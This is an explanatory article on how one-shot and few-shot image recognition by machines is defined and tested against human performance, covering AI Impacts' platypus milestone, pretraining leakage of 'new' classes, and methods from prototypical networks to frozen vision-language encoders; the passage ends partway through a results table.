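# One-shot and low-data learning: how machines are tested against human performance

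## What the one-shot recognition milestone asks for

One-shot learning means learning to recognise or use a new class of thing from a single labelled example. People do this all the time. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a child who can recognise giraffes after seeing one picture in a book, whereas the deep learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of pictures. Low-data learning is a broader category that means reaching a stated level of skill from a small, stated quantity of examples, text or playing time. Since 2016, forecasting sites and surveys of AI researchers have treated these abilities as milestones. Each milestone is defined in a few lines of text, and whether a machine has reached it depends heavily on how a reader interprets them.

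The one-shot recognition milestone comes from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI by AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who describe the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), developed the questions through interviews with machine learning researchers. They then surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and 352 responded. The survey included 32 narrow tasks, and each respondent saw four.

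The milestone in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) requires a system to "see only one labeled image of a new object" and then recognise that object in real-world scenes "to the extent that a typical human can", "including in a wide variety of settings". For example, after seeing one image of a platypus, the system should recognise platypuses in nature photos. It may train on labelled images of other objects. Survey respondents also read a short note, preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, saying that deep networks often needed hundreds of examples but that work on one-shot learning had begun.

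A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), included one-shot learning again. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues put the platypus test to researchers in 2023 with the same wording. AI Impacts calls its tasks "relatively well specified", which seems fair for 2016. But Grace, Salvatier and colleagues left this one out of their main chart, which they limited to milestones that a short label could describe accurately.

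### The vocabulary, with five animals

Suppose a network has trained on many thousands of labelled photographs of dogs, ducks, horses and beavers, and a researcher wants to test it on the platypus, echidna, numbat, quoll and bilby, which it has not trained on. The animals it trained on are the base classes, and the new ones are the novel classes. Hariharan and Girshick (2016) built their test around this division in *Low-shot Visual Recognition by Shrinking and Hallucinating Features*. In a long first phase, the system learns from the base classes how to represent images. In a short second phase, it receives very few examples of each novel class. Large-scale training before the test is generally called pretraining.

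An ordinary image-recognition test uses new photographs of classes the model trained on, such as dogs, while a few-shot test uses classes that were left out of training entirely. *One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) defines the few-shot split this way, with no class appearing in both the training and test sets.

The researcher now gives the network a support set of five labelled photographs, one of each animal. The network then has to assign one of the five names to each of fifteen unlabelled photographs, called queries, which show each animal three times. A support set and its queries make up an episode, and a full test usually averages results over many episodes with different classes and photographs. An episode with five classes and one labelled example of each is called "5-way 1-shot", and random guessing gets one query in five right on average.

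If the researcher supplies five photographs of each animal, the task becomes 5-way 5-shot. This is few-shot learning, in which the system gets a few labelled examples per class, usually two to sixteen. Some papers, including *Learning from Few Examples* (2022), count one-shot as the smallest case of few-shot, so a reader can't tell from a headline about "few-shot" performance how many examples the system had. If the researcher supplies no photographs, only names or a description (small, brown, flat tail, bill like a duck's), the task is zero-shot recognition.

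One way for a network to use a single picture is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent images. Training gives similar images similar embeddings, so the network can give each query the name of the support photograph with the nearest embedding. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) describes a well-known design of this kind. A newer way is in-context learning. The researcher puts the labelled photographs and the query into the prompt of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model answers without any change to its weights. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tests current models this way.

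### The platypus test, clause by clause

The phrase *one labelled image* could mean that the system sees only one image of the new object, with a label, or that it sees one labelled image and perhaps thousands of unlabelled ones. AI Impacts' example, "only one image of a platypus", favours the first reading because it omits "labelled". The milestone doesn't specify who picks the image or whether it may be a drawing, like the giraffe in the picture book. If the label is the word "platypus", a system that has read about platypuses can draw on much more information than one picture provides.

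The milestone also doesn't specify whether the system may generate extra examples for itself. Hariharan and Girshick point out that a learner given a single photograph of a bird perched on a branch could wrongly conclude that the species never flies. Their method learns from the base classes how perched birds relate to flying ones, then uses that pattern to "hallucinate" more examples of the new bird (as feature vectors, not pictures). This is probably allowed, since the learner has still seen only one real image.

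A deeper problem, which Ogata and colleagues take from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that one image does not settle what a new word refers to. They define a class by a set of visual attributes that every member must have. Any non-empty subset of the example's attributes could then define the class, so an image with *k* attributes allows 2^*k* − 1 candidate definitions.

If the platypus photograph has four attributes (a bill, a flat tail, brown fur and water), there are 15 candidate rules for recognizing a platypus, each requiring one or more of those attributes. Adding a photograph of a beaver with the same tail, fur and water, labelled as not a platypus, rules out the seven candidates that don't require a bill. The remaining eight still give different answers for a platypus in a keeper's hands on dry land, because "bill" accepts it and "bill with water" rejects it. Ogata and colleagues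 call a support set sufficient only when all the surviving candidates give the same answer on every query. By that standard, one photograph is almost never sufficient, and whoever passes the platypus test does so using knowledge from elsewhere about how animals vary.

Both words in "new object" are ambiguous. In 2016, "new" naturally meant absent from the labelled training set, which anyone could check by reading a list of classes. Newness is much harder to establish for a model pretrained on a large part of the web. The platypus is now a poor choice for testing people as well as machines, because most adults have seen pictures of one and the test would largely measure their memory. "Object" could mean a species, as in the platypus example, or a single item such as a particular mug, and telling that mug from other mugs is a different skill from recognising a species.

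*Real-world scenes.* Nature photos are cluttered, and the animal may be small or half hidden, so a test on neatly cropped portraits would not qualify. It is less clear what "recognize" means. It could mean saying whether a platypus is present, pointing to it, or choosing its name from a list. In a 5-way episode, every query belongs to one of five known classes, so a system can succeed by elimination. Someone looking for platypuses in holiday photos can't rely on elimination and must also reject otters and beavers. Hariharan and Girshick came somewhat closer to this by making the system choose among base and novel classes together, partly to check that gains on the novel classes did not greatly reduce accuracy on the base classes.

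People can do more with one example than recognize others like it. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the paper behind several of the survey's items, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) note that someone who sees one unfamiliar written character, or one odd two-wheeled vehicle, can also produce new examples, break it into parts and invent related concepts. AI Impacts included only recognition in its milestone, so a system could meet it and still fall well short of what Lake and colleagues mean by learning a concept.

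The clause about "a wide variety of settings" follows an "i.e.", so it explains the human standard rather than adding a separate one. If ordinary people cannot make out a platypus in murky water at dusk, a machine that also fails there can still meet the standard. It is unclear how many settings count as a wide variety, and whether the machine must match people in each of them or only on average. An average can hide a complete failure on, say, animals seen from behind.

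"A typical human" excludes experts and people with unusual exposure to animals, but the phrase leaves most of the test undefined. Testers have to recruit people, find an animal those people don't know, and decide how long they may look at the example and whether they may look back at it. Testers also have to decide how close the machine must come to human performance to satisfy "to the extent that." The plain reading is equal average accuracy on the same photographs, though a stricter judge might require equal accuracy in every kind of scene.

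The milestone allows the machine to train on other objects. This is its most generous condition, and the test would make little sense without it. Critics told Lake and colleagues that comparing how fast people and networks learn is unfair, because people have years of experience and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed that people never start from scratch, "and that is the secret to their success", but concluded that machines should therefore face the same kind of task. Training on other objects gives the machine prior experience too. It also provides negative examples, such as beavers, which a single photograph of a platypus lacks.

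AI Impacts allows training on labelled images of other objects, but sets no limit on how many objects there may be or how closely they may resemble the new one. If the new object is a platypus, a system trained on every other Australian mammal probably has an easier task than one trained on furniture. AI Impacts also doesn't mention captions, video, unlabelled photographs or encyclopedia articles about the platypus, and today's vision-language models learn from such material. A strict judge could read the omission as a ban, in which case hardly any current model would qualify, while a lenient judge could allow the material because people read about animals too.

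### The other low-data tasks on the list

Five more of the 2016 tasks limit what the system may learn from. Side by side with the platypus test, they look like this:

| Task | Skill | Budget of new material | People to match | Other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platypus test | Recognise a new object in real-world scenes | One labelled image | A typical human | Labelled images of other objects |
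| Grouping unseen objects | Sort images into their correct classes | No labelled images of those classes | None named | A similar labelled dataset with completely different classes |
| Atari | Outperform people on 50% of the games | 20 minutes of training play | Human novices | No game-specific knowledge |
| Random computer game | Play about as well as a person, difficult games included | Under 10 minutes of game time | A human novice | Other games |
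| Go | Defeat the best players | As many games as the best players have played | The best Go players | Not stated |
| New language | Translate a text into English | One document in both languages | A team of human experts | Not stated |

Nearly all of these tasks require a system to reach a given skill, with a given amount of new material, as well as a given group of people does. The exception is the grouping task, which has no human comparison. Its standard is the word "correctly", which taken literally would allow no mistakes. The task also differs from zero-shot recognition, because the system gets neither names nor descriptions and only has to group similar items together.

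The budgets for games come from a comparison by Lake and colleagues. The deep Q-network, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, had about 924 hours of play on each game, while a professional tester had about two. For Go, they compared AlphaGo's 100 million or more games with perhaps 50,000 in the whole career of the champion Lee Sedol. The budgets limit how much a system can play, but not how much computing it can use. The deep Q-network went over each stored frame about eight times on average, and the Atari task allows a system to spend a week processing its 20 minutes of play.

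Each comparison with humans leaves something unclear. In the random-game task, the limit of less than ten minutes may apply to both the novice and the machine, or only to the machine. The Go task bases the machine's limit on the human's, but AI Impacts did not say whether studying records of other people's games counts toward it. For the new-language task, the authors specified that every word of the text appears in the bilingual document and that the language is difficult. They did not mention earlier training on other languages, although they expressly allowed it for a related task, translating speech from subtitled films.

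### What a judge has to decide, in order

A judge can close all these gaps, and the order matters because the later choices depend on the earlier ones.

1. Is the claim about a working system or about feasibility? AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year if it chose to. A successful test therefore settles the matter in favour, but the lack of one does not settle it against.
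2. Which class is new, and what shows that it is new to the system and to the people alike? The photographs can wait until this has an answer.
3. What may the system have learned from beforehand? The judge has to rule on text and unlabelled images as well as on labelled images of other objects, and on close relatives of the new class.
4. What exactly is the one example? This covers who picks it, whether a real name comes with it, and whether the system may manufacture variations.
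5. What counts as recognising? Choosing among five names is much easier than finding the animal in a pile of photographs that mostly show something else.
6. Which scenes go into the test, and does the result rest on the average or on the worst of them?
7. Which people take the test, and under what conditions? They need the same example and the same queries as the machine, so nobody can measure them before steps 2 to 6 are complete.
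8. How far behind those people may the machine fall and still pass? The judge should fix this number before seeing either score.

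## Deciding what counts as a new class and a single example

Researchers testing a pretrained model usually can't exclude the test classes from its training, because another organisation collected the data, mostly from the web, and may never have published it. CLIP, for example, is an OpenAI model trained to match web images with their captions. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) think CLIP had almost certainly already seen most of the cars, birds and other classes used to test its few-shot learning. In *Seeing Before Naming*, Adineera and Kim (2026) use "novel" only for the classes a test asks about, and warn that researchers can't call a class absent from pretraining without a separate audit of the data.

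### Five ways for a class to leak in

Leaks are easiest to find in labelled images. Captioned images are much harder to search, because a caption may not name what the picture shows. A search of captions for "platypus" would miss a platypus photograph captioned "best day of the holiday". Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same concepts in the pictures and captions of five pretraining datasets in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, and found no match between the two in 5% to 36% of the pairs.

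A model can also learn about a class from text, without seeing a picture. If it has read that quolls are spotted marsupials, the name alone may be enough when it has to pick one of five names for a spotted marsupial. Longer descriptions provide more information, though perhaps less than one would expect. *FishNet++* (2025) gave models descriptions of 35,133 fish species, and every model struggled to match photographs to the descriptions. But distinguishing one fish species from thousands of others is harder than recognizing a mammal with a bill.

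How new a class is to a model also depends on whether the model has seen similar classes. Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, leaving out all the dogs, all the birds or all the vehicles. They then taught each model the missing classes using one to sixteen examples. Their best method averaged 20% accuracy on vehicles, 18% on birds and 10% on dogs. By their measure of similarity, dogs were the least like the rest of ImageNet, so the model had less related knowledge to build on.

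A model could have learned about the platypus by all five routes. The platypus is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so in 2016 checking the class list would have been enough to rule it out as a new class for any network trained on ImageNet. A current vision-language model has almost certainly been trained on captioned photographs of platypuses, their name and encyclopedia articles about them, along with many examples of beavers and ducks. Such a model can get its "one-shot" score from memory, without using the example photograph.

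A tester can easily check whether a model already knows a class from its name by running the same queries with the name and no photograph. If the model scores 95% without the photograph and 96% with it, the photograph has added one percentage point. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the photograph only to attach a name to a category it could already distinguish from others.

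### How far exposure predicts recognition

Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in pretraining data and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators. For CLIP, recognition by name rose roughly with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(number of matching image–caption pairs)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points. Going from 100 platypus pictures to 1,000 would help about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and also in models trained entirely on synthetic pictures. They also built a test from the 290 rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet,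 by up to 20 points, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

Later work has mostly extended the finding. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) finds the same trend on ImageNet classes, though accuracy is low on some common ones. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that accuracy also depends on how often two words appear together in captions. This matters for the "variety of settings" in the platypus test, because a familiar animal in an unfamiliar place may still be hard to recognize. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses word frequency in Google Books as a stand-in for secret training data, and finds that this frequency correlates with the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL at recognizing emotions.

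Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts in *What Remains OOD?* and found that newer models did not always do better.

Correlations like these may have other causes, since common things may also be easier to recognise. Kravets and colleagues intervened directly by locating the weights in CLIP that mattered for a set of test classes but not for other classes, and shrinking them until the model could no longer name the test classes. They then ran the usual few-shot methods. The average accuracy of CoOp, which uses the examples to tune the wording of the prompt, fell from 71.4% to 15.3% over seven datasets. With a single example per class, it scored 8%. The 13 existing methods lost about 55 percentage points on average, so most of what looked like learning from a few examples had come from pretraining. A method developed by Kravets and colleagues fell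 only from 75% to 56%, which shows that the loss depends partly on how a system uses its examples.

For *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected photographs of 674 classes whose names never occur in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image–caption pairs, and 324 classes whose names do. A CLIP model trained on that set grouped images of the two kinds almost equally well, with 63% clustering accuracy for the classes with missing names and 68% for the others. It was far worse at recognising the classes with missing names by name. One labelled photograph of such a class may therefore do little more than name a group the model has already formed. However, Chen and colleagues checked only the words in the captions, so the training images may well have included some of these classes under other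 captions.

### Keeping the class out, and what that costs

No remedy closes every route:

| Remedy | Images of the class | Its name | Written descriptions | Close relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the class out of training | Closed, except for what the filter misses | Open if the language model was trained separately | Open in the same case | Open unless held out too |
| Use a made-up name or mask the name | Open | Closed | Open once the model recognises the picture | Open |
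| Make artificial objects | Closed until someone publishes them | Closed | Closed | Partly closed |
| Use a class newer than the training cutoff | Closed if no earlier photographs exist | Closed | Closed | Open |

The cleanest way to ensure that a class is new to a model is to hold it out of the training data, but this is close to impossible for anyone who doesn't train the model. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes how to do it for the stage at which a language model learns to use images. The researchers deleted every image-text pair whose text named the object or whose image probably showed it, which removed at most 9% of the data. The finished system's language model could still recognise the deleted concepts in text.

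Outsiders who have a model's weights can try to make it unlearn a class. Kravets and colleagues did this, and the loss of general knowledge was mostly below 3%. They consider unlearning a good substitute for retraining, and most methods scored similarly with either. But their own method scored 35% on birds that a model had unlearned and 18% on birds that a model had never been trained on, so unlearning probably leaves some knowledge behind. Outsiders also can't use it on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

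A tester can easily change the name, for example by calling the platypus a "wug" or labeling it "class A". Adineera and Kim hide the names at test time after giving their system 16 images per class, and report 47% average accuracy across 14 domains. A model that can already recognize platypuses can still link the new name to them, so renaming makes sense only in combination with another remedy. Renaming also removes part of the task, since the original milestone did not require the label to be uninformative.

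Artificial objects have the advantage of being new to people as well as machines. Psychologists have used invented figures called Greebles. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, points out that people learned to recognise them from different viewpoints only after sufficient training. Such objects are less realistic, though, and performance on a rendered figurine against a grey background is a poor guide to performance on nature photographs. Someone also has to design the objects and keep them off the web. Characters from unfamiliar alphabets, as in the Omniglot dataset, are less artificial, but how new they are depends on how many other alphabets the system has practised on.

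The most natural option is a class that was first defined after the model's training cutoff. Ogata and colleagues use newly described species, and *TerraIncognita* (2025) is a continually updated benchmark of insects new to science. Such classes are scarce, and they stop being new once a later model trains on them. The tester also needs to know the cutoff and switch off web search. Even then, the model may have seen a species before it was named, because hikers may have posted photos of it for years under the name of a better-known relative.

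The best choice for the platypus test is probably a newly described species or a purpose-made physical object, given an invented name, with the name-only run as a control. The system may still have seen close relatives of the new class, but the milestone allows that.

### Counting the one

Crops, flips and recoloured copies of one photograph add no new facts about the class, but they can still help a system learn a good deal. If a system is allowed to imagine extra examples, there is no reason to forbid these copies. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compares a model trained on 14 million images with one trained on 940 million. The two are about equally robust to distorted pictures, and the gap in image counts nearly vanishes when counting every altered copy shown during training instead of every original. A claim of one-shot learning should therefore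 report both the one real image and the number of variations the system made from it.

In video, each new angle of an object is new evidence. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses a dataset called Toybox, which shows 360 objects, mostly toys, in about 2.3 million frames, or some 6,400 frames per object. Calling one of those toys "one example" would be accurate in a sense but very misleading. Likewise, someone who watches a live platypus for ten seconds has seen much more than one picture, so a fair comparison gives the person and the machine the same still image.

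Deciding how to count negative examples is harder. Ogata and colleagues give a model one positive image and a few negatives, and say so. In a 5-way 1-shot episode, the support photographs of the other four classes also serve as negative examples of a platypus, which is easy to overlook. The milestone's rules allow a photograph of a beaver labelled "beaver", but one chosen because the beaver resembles a platypus in everything except the bill is more like a hint from the teacher.

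Instructions can give hints too. "Look at the mouth" identifies the distinguishing feature, and "these are all mammals" rules out many wrong answers. Ogata and colleagues found that explicit guidance on how to reason brought only limited gains on the most closely related species. People should still read the same instructions as the machine, and any practice round counts as data for both.

### Whether pretraining is a fair counterpart to a childhood

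Hernandez-Garcia objects to the giraffe example that Vinyals and colleagues used to introduce one-shot learning, because children learn from more than a single example. Parents point at things and name them, and children see objects turn slowly and can pick them up. In this view, evolution also provides something like a pretrained model, tuned over millions of years, so training a network from random weights resembles evolution more than it resembles an adult learning a new word. Human vision also has trouble outside its own training data. For example, people are bad at recognising upside-down faces, presumably because they rarely see any. If all this counts as preparation, machines should also be allowed pretraining.

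Those who disagree point to how much children have already seen. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* reports a test of 146 children and adolescents and nine adults on distorted pictures, and estimates how many "images" each age group has seen. The estimates depend on what counts as an image. The lowest assumes a new image every minute, and the highest assumes one for every eye fixation, or about 2.6 a second at ages four to six. The first three rows below are simple calculations for a five-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day.

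| Learner | Amount of visual experience |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old, one image a minute | 1.3 million |
| Five-year-old, one image a second | 79 million |
| Five-year-old, every fixation | 200 million |
| Adolescent of 13 to 15, every fixation | 779 million |
| ResNeXt, trained on ImageNet | 1.3 million images |
| CLIP models trained on LAION-400M | About 400 million image–caption pairs |
| SWAG, an image model from 2022 | 3.6 billion images, most seen twice, or 7.2 billion in all |

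SWAG was about as robust as the adolescents, but it had been trained on roughly ten times as many images as they had seen, even by the count most favorable to the model. Distortion reduced accuracy only slightly more in children as young as four to six than in adults. The kind of experience also differs, since toddlers see a few objects repeatedly, while a web dataset contains an enormous range of things, many of them only a handful of times, with text attached.

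The amount of earlier experience matters a great deal to anyone asking whether machines learn as efficiently as people, but it matters less for the platypus test, which sets no limit on earlier training. Both sides are arguing about general experience. Evolution prepared people to recognise animals without giving them labelled photographs of a platypus, so a judge can accept all of Hernandez-Garcia's points about evolution and childhood and still require that the machine has never seen the test class.

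### Models trained on what children see

Training a model on something like a child's own experience allows a more direct comparison between machines and people. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated that the algorithms of the time would need a million to a billion years of natural viewing to match people on ImageNet. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, reached a much lower estimate by increasing the model size and image resolution along with the amount of data. The models were trained on up to about 5,000 hours of video, mostly from head cameras worn by adults. The largest had the right answer among its top five guesses 71% of the time, compared with at least 90% for people. Orhan projected that a model four times as large, trained on 20,000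 hours of video with four times as many pixels per image, would reach 94%.

In that projection, Orhan counts 20,000 hours as 2.3 years, which assumes that a child never sleeps. The model also gets 2% of ImageNet's labels, or about 26 labelled pictures per class. With half as many, the projection drops to 84%. It extrapolates few-shot performance after a lot of viewing without labels, and does not cover learning a class from one picture.

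Other researchers have used SAYCam, a dataset of head-camera recordings from three young children. A 2024 model called CVCL learned to link some words to objects from 61 hours of one child's video and the speech around it. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extends the work to all three children, with seven times as much transcribed speech. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) attributes to Bowers the objection that such models train on shuffled data in repeated passes, whereas a child experiences each day once and in order. Bowers thinks this difference undermines any conclusion about human learning.

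*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) partly answers Bowers. Its network is given one full video frame and a tenth of the next, a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest. To do so it must learn how things move. After training, a short program can use the network to perform other tasks without any labels. To outline a cup, for example, the program shifts one small patch of the cup and marks which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. After training on 868 hours of video recorded from children, the model judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy and came close to specially trained systems at tracking motion and separating objects. It did about as well on most tasks when trained on 132 hours from a single child. The same was true after one pass through that child's recordings in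 order of age, shuffled only within windows of up to a day.

Aw and colleagues wrote the short programs by hand and compare them to circuits that might have evolved. They also leave out named categories, which the platypus test is about.

The children's data have proved hardest to use for learning names. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two standard kinds of vision-language model on 863 hours from the same collection of recordings and tested them on words from their own training vocabulary. The models scored 54% and 51%, where guessing would score 50%. The same designs reached 67% and 62% when trained on a similar amount of ordinary captioned pictures, but their scores fell step by step to chance when Lin and colleagues deliberately mismatched the captions. In a child's recordings, what people say has little to do with what is in view, and children probably use gaze,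 pointing and memory of earlier events to help them. Today's large models learn from pictures that someone has already matched with words, so in that respect their pretraining is easier than a child's learning, even if it is much longer.

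## How a system learns a class from one image

One photograph holds far too little information to set the millions of weights in an image network. A network trained from scratch on a single photograph of a platypus would just memorise it. Every method that works therefore starts from something learned or built beforehand, such as a way of comparing images, a good set of starting weights, or a theory of how the objects are produced. Researchers worked mainly on these three approaches between 2015 and 2019. Current systems mostly start from a large pretrained network instead, and either add a simple classifier or put the example in a prompt.

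### Comparing embeddings

An early approach trains a network to judge whether two images show the same thing, rather than to name what one image shows. In 2005 Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun trained a network on pairs of face photographs so that pictures of the same person got similar embeddings and pictures of different people got dissimilar ones. Such a network can compare people who were not in its training data. Siamese networks for one-shot recognition work the same way. Both images pass through the same network with the same weights, and the query image gets the label of the closest example.

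The matching networks of Vinyals and colleagues changed the training. A Siamese network practises on pairs, but the test asks it to choose among several classes, so Vinyals and colleagues trained their network on thousands of small episodes that looked like the test. Their network also lets every labelled example vote on the query:

predicted label = Σᵢ *a*(query, example *i*) · label *i*

The weights *a* come from a softmax over similarities. A softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

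*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* simplified this further. Its network *f* turns each image into an embedding, and the average embedding of a class's examples becomes the class's prototype *c*. The probability that a query *x* belongs to class *k* is then

p(*k* | *x*) = exp(−d(*f*(*x*), *c*ₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(*f*(*x*), *c*ⱼ))

where d is normally the squared distance. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the network places one platypus photograph at (2, 1), one echidna at (0, 2) and one quoll at (1, −1), and the query lands at (1.5, 1).

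| Class | Prototype | Squared distance to query | exp(−distance) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platypus | (2, 1) | 0.25 | 0.779 | 93.6% |
| Echidna | (0, 2) | 3.25 | 0.039 | 4.7% |
| Quoll | (1, −1) | 4.25 | 0.014 | 1.7% |

During training, the network adjusts its weights over many episodes drawn from the base classes to raise the probability of the right class. At test time, only the prototypes change. With one example per class, the prototype is that example, and the method is the same as a matching network that uses the same distance.

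The rule assumes that the images of a class form one cluster around a centre. With a single example, it also assumes that the example lies near that centre, so an unusual photograph, such as one of a platypus seen from behind, puts the prototype in the wrong place. More examples help only if the class is one cluster. If pictures of swimming platypuses lie around (2, 1) and pictures of platypuses in a keeper's hands lie around (−2, 1), the average of one of each is (0, 1), where there may be no platypus pictures. An echidna at (0, 1.4) would then be closer to the platypus prototype than to the echidna prototype.

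A learned comparison also depends on which differences mattered in training. Vinyals and colleagues removed 118 random classes from ImageNet, trained matching networks on the rest, and got 93.2% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot episodes with the missing classes. Embeddings from an ordinary classifier, trained without episodes, got 87.6%. When they removed the 118 dog classes instead, matching networks got 58.8% and the ordinary embeddings 59.8%, so episode training no longer helped. They suggest that this happened because the training episodes mixed unrelated classes, while the test required telling similar breeds apart. For the platypus test, this means that success at telling a platypus from teapots and lorries is weak evidence that a system can tell one from an otter.

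A system can also learn the distance itself. In *Learning to Compare*, Sung, Yang and colleagues (2017) fed the features of the query and the example into a second small network, which outputs a score from 0 (no match) to 1 (match). Their relation network can learn comparisons that a plain distance misses. But it is still trained on base classes, so its design does not protect it from the dog problem.

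### Learning a starting point that adapts fast

Comparison methods leave the network alone when a new class arrives. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, took the opposite route. Their method, known as MAML, does update the weights on the new examples, but first looks for starting weights from which a very small update is enough. Training repeats four steps:

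1. Draw several practice tasks from the base classes, such as telling five known animals apart from one photograph of each.
2. For each task *i*, begin with the shared weights θ and take a small step that reduces the error *L*ᵢ on its examples: θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇*L*ᵢ(θ). This is the inner loop. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step.
3. Test the adapted weights θ′ᵢ on other photographs of the same five animals.
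4. Change the shared starting weights so that the errors in step 3 go down: θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ*L*ᵢ(θ′ᵢ). This is the outer loop, and β is its step size.

Ordinary pretraining trains the weights to do well as they are, whereas in the last formula θ is optimized only for how well the network does after the inner step. Good starting weights may therefore do poorly on every practice task before that step. Training takes a lot of computation because the outer gradient has to pass back through the inner one. Finn and colleagues also tried a version that reduces the computation by leaving out this extra calculation.

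At test time, the system takes one or a few inner steps on the images of the platypus and the other four animals, then classifies the queries. MAML relies on the new task resembling the practice tasks and on a short step in weight space being enough to reach a solution. It typically fails by adapting to the wrong feature. If the only platypus photograph shows a river and the other four animals stand on dry land, a step that makes the network respond to water reduces the error just as well as one that makes it respond to the bill. Practice can discourage this only if backgrounds were equally misleading in the practice tasks. MAML remains attractive partly because the same two loops also work for predicting numbers and for learning games, where there may be no classes to compare.

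### Writing a character as a program

Bayesian program learning treats a handwritten character as the output of a small program that describes how it was drawn. The program specifies the number of pen strokes, the short movements that make up each one, and how the strokes connect (for example, "begin the second stroke in the middle of the first"). Running the program again gives a slightly different drawing, as when a person writes the same letter twice. Lake and colleagues discuss the method at length in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* because it can do more with a character than recognise it.

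The model assigns a probability to the whole process:

P(program) × P(pen movements | program) × P(image | pen movements)

The model learns from recorded drawings in other alphabets how common different strokes are and how much people's handwriting varies. Given one image of a new character, it searches for the drawing programs that best explain the image. To classify a query image, it calculates how probable that image would be under the program found for each example.

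A capital T shows why this can work from one example. Its program has a horizontal stroke and a vertical stroke that starts at the middle of the first. If the vertical stroke in a second drawing starts slightly to the left, the same program can still produce it with a small wobble of the pen. If the vertical stroke crosses the horizontal one, as in a plus sign, the program has to change and the probability drops sharply. The model can also draw new examples of the character and divide it into parts.

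A weakness of Bayesian program learning is that a person has to supply the theory. A theory based on pen strokes works well for handwriting but doesn't help with photographs, where the image depends on the animal's posture, whether its fur is wet or dry, the light and the camera. The search for a program can also go wrong, for instance by treating two touching strokes as one. The method is relevant to the platypus test mainly because it shows how much a system can learn from one example when its prior knowledge fits the domain.

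### A frozen encoder with a simple classifier

For photographs, most of these methods have been replaced by large pretrained encoders, the parts of networks that turn images into embeddings. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) show in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* that little has to be added to the encoder. They pass each labelled photograph through a frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed while the system learns the new classes, and fit a logistic regression to the embeddings. The regression gives each class one list of weights and scores a query by a weighted sum of the numbers in the query's embedding. Once the embeddings are stored, fitting the regression takes seconds on a home graphics card.

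Encoders trained on captioned images have a second source of information. They place text in the same space as pictures, so the phrase "a photo of a platypus" has an embedding of its own, ideally close to where the platypus photographs are. Bensaid and colleagues treat the name as additional examples. If a class has *n* photographs with average embedding *x̄*, and its name has embedding *t*, the best estimate of the centre of the class is

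(*n* · *x̄* + κ · *t*) / (*n* + κ)

κ is the number of photographs the name counts for. It equals σ²/τ², where σ² measures how widely the images of a class scatter around their centre and τ² measures how far names tend to be from that centre. κ is large when images are scattered and names are accurate. Bensaid and colleagues tried several values and found that 4 worked best for CLIP and 8 for a newer encoder, PE-Core-L. At κ = 8, the name has eight ninths of the weight with one photograph and a third with sixteen.

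The table gives their results on eleven standard datasets with PE-Core-L, using the names. The system has to choose among all the classes in a dataset, not just five.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | 1 example per class | 16 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects and animals | 1,000 | 82.7% | 84.7% |
| Caltech101 | Objects | 100 | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| OxfordPets | Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
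| StanfordCars | Car models | 196 | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Flowers102 | Flowers | 102 | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Food101 | Dishes | 101 | 94.0% | 94.6% |
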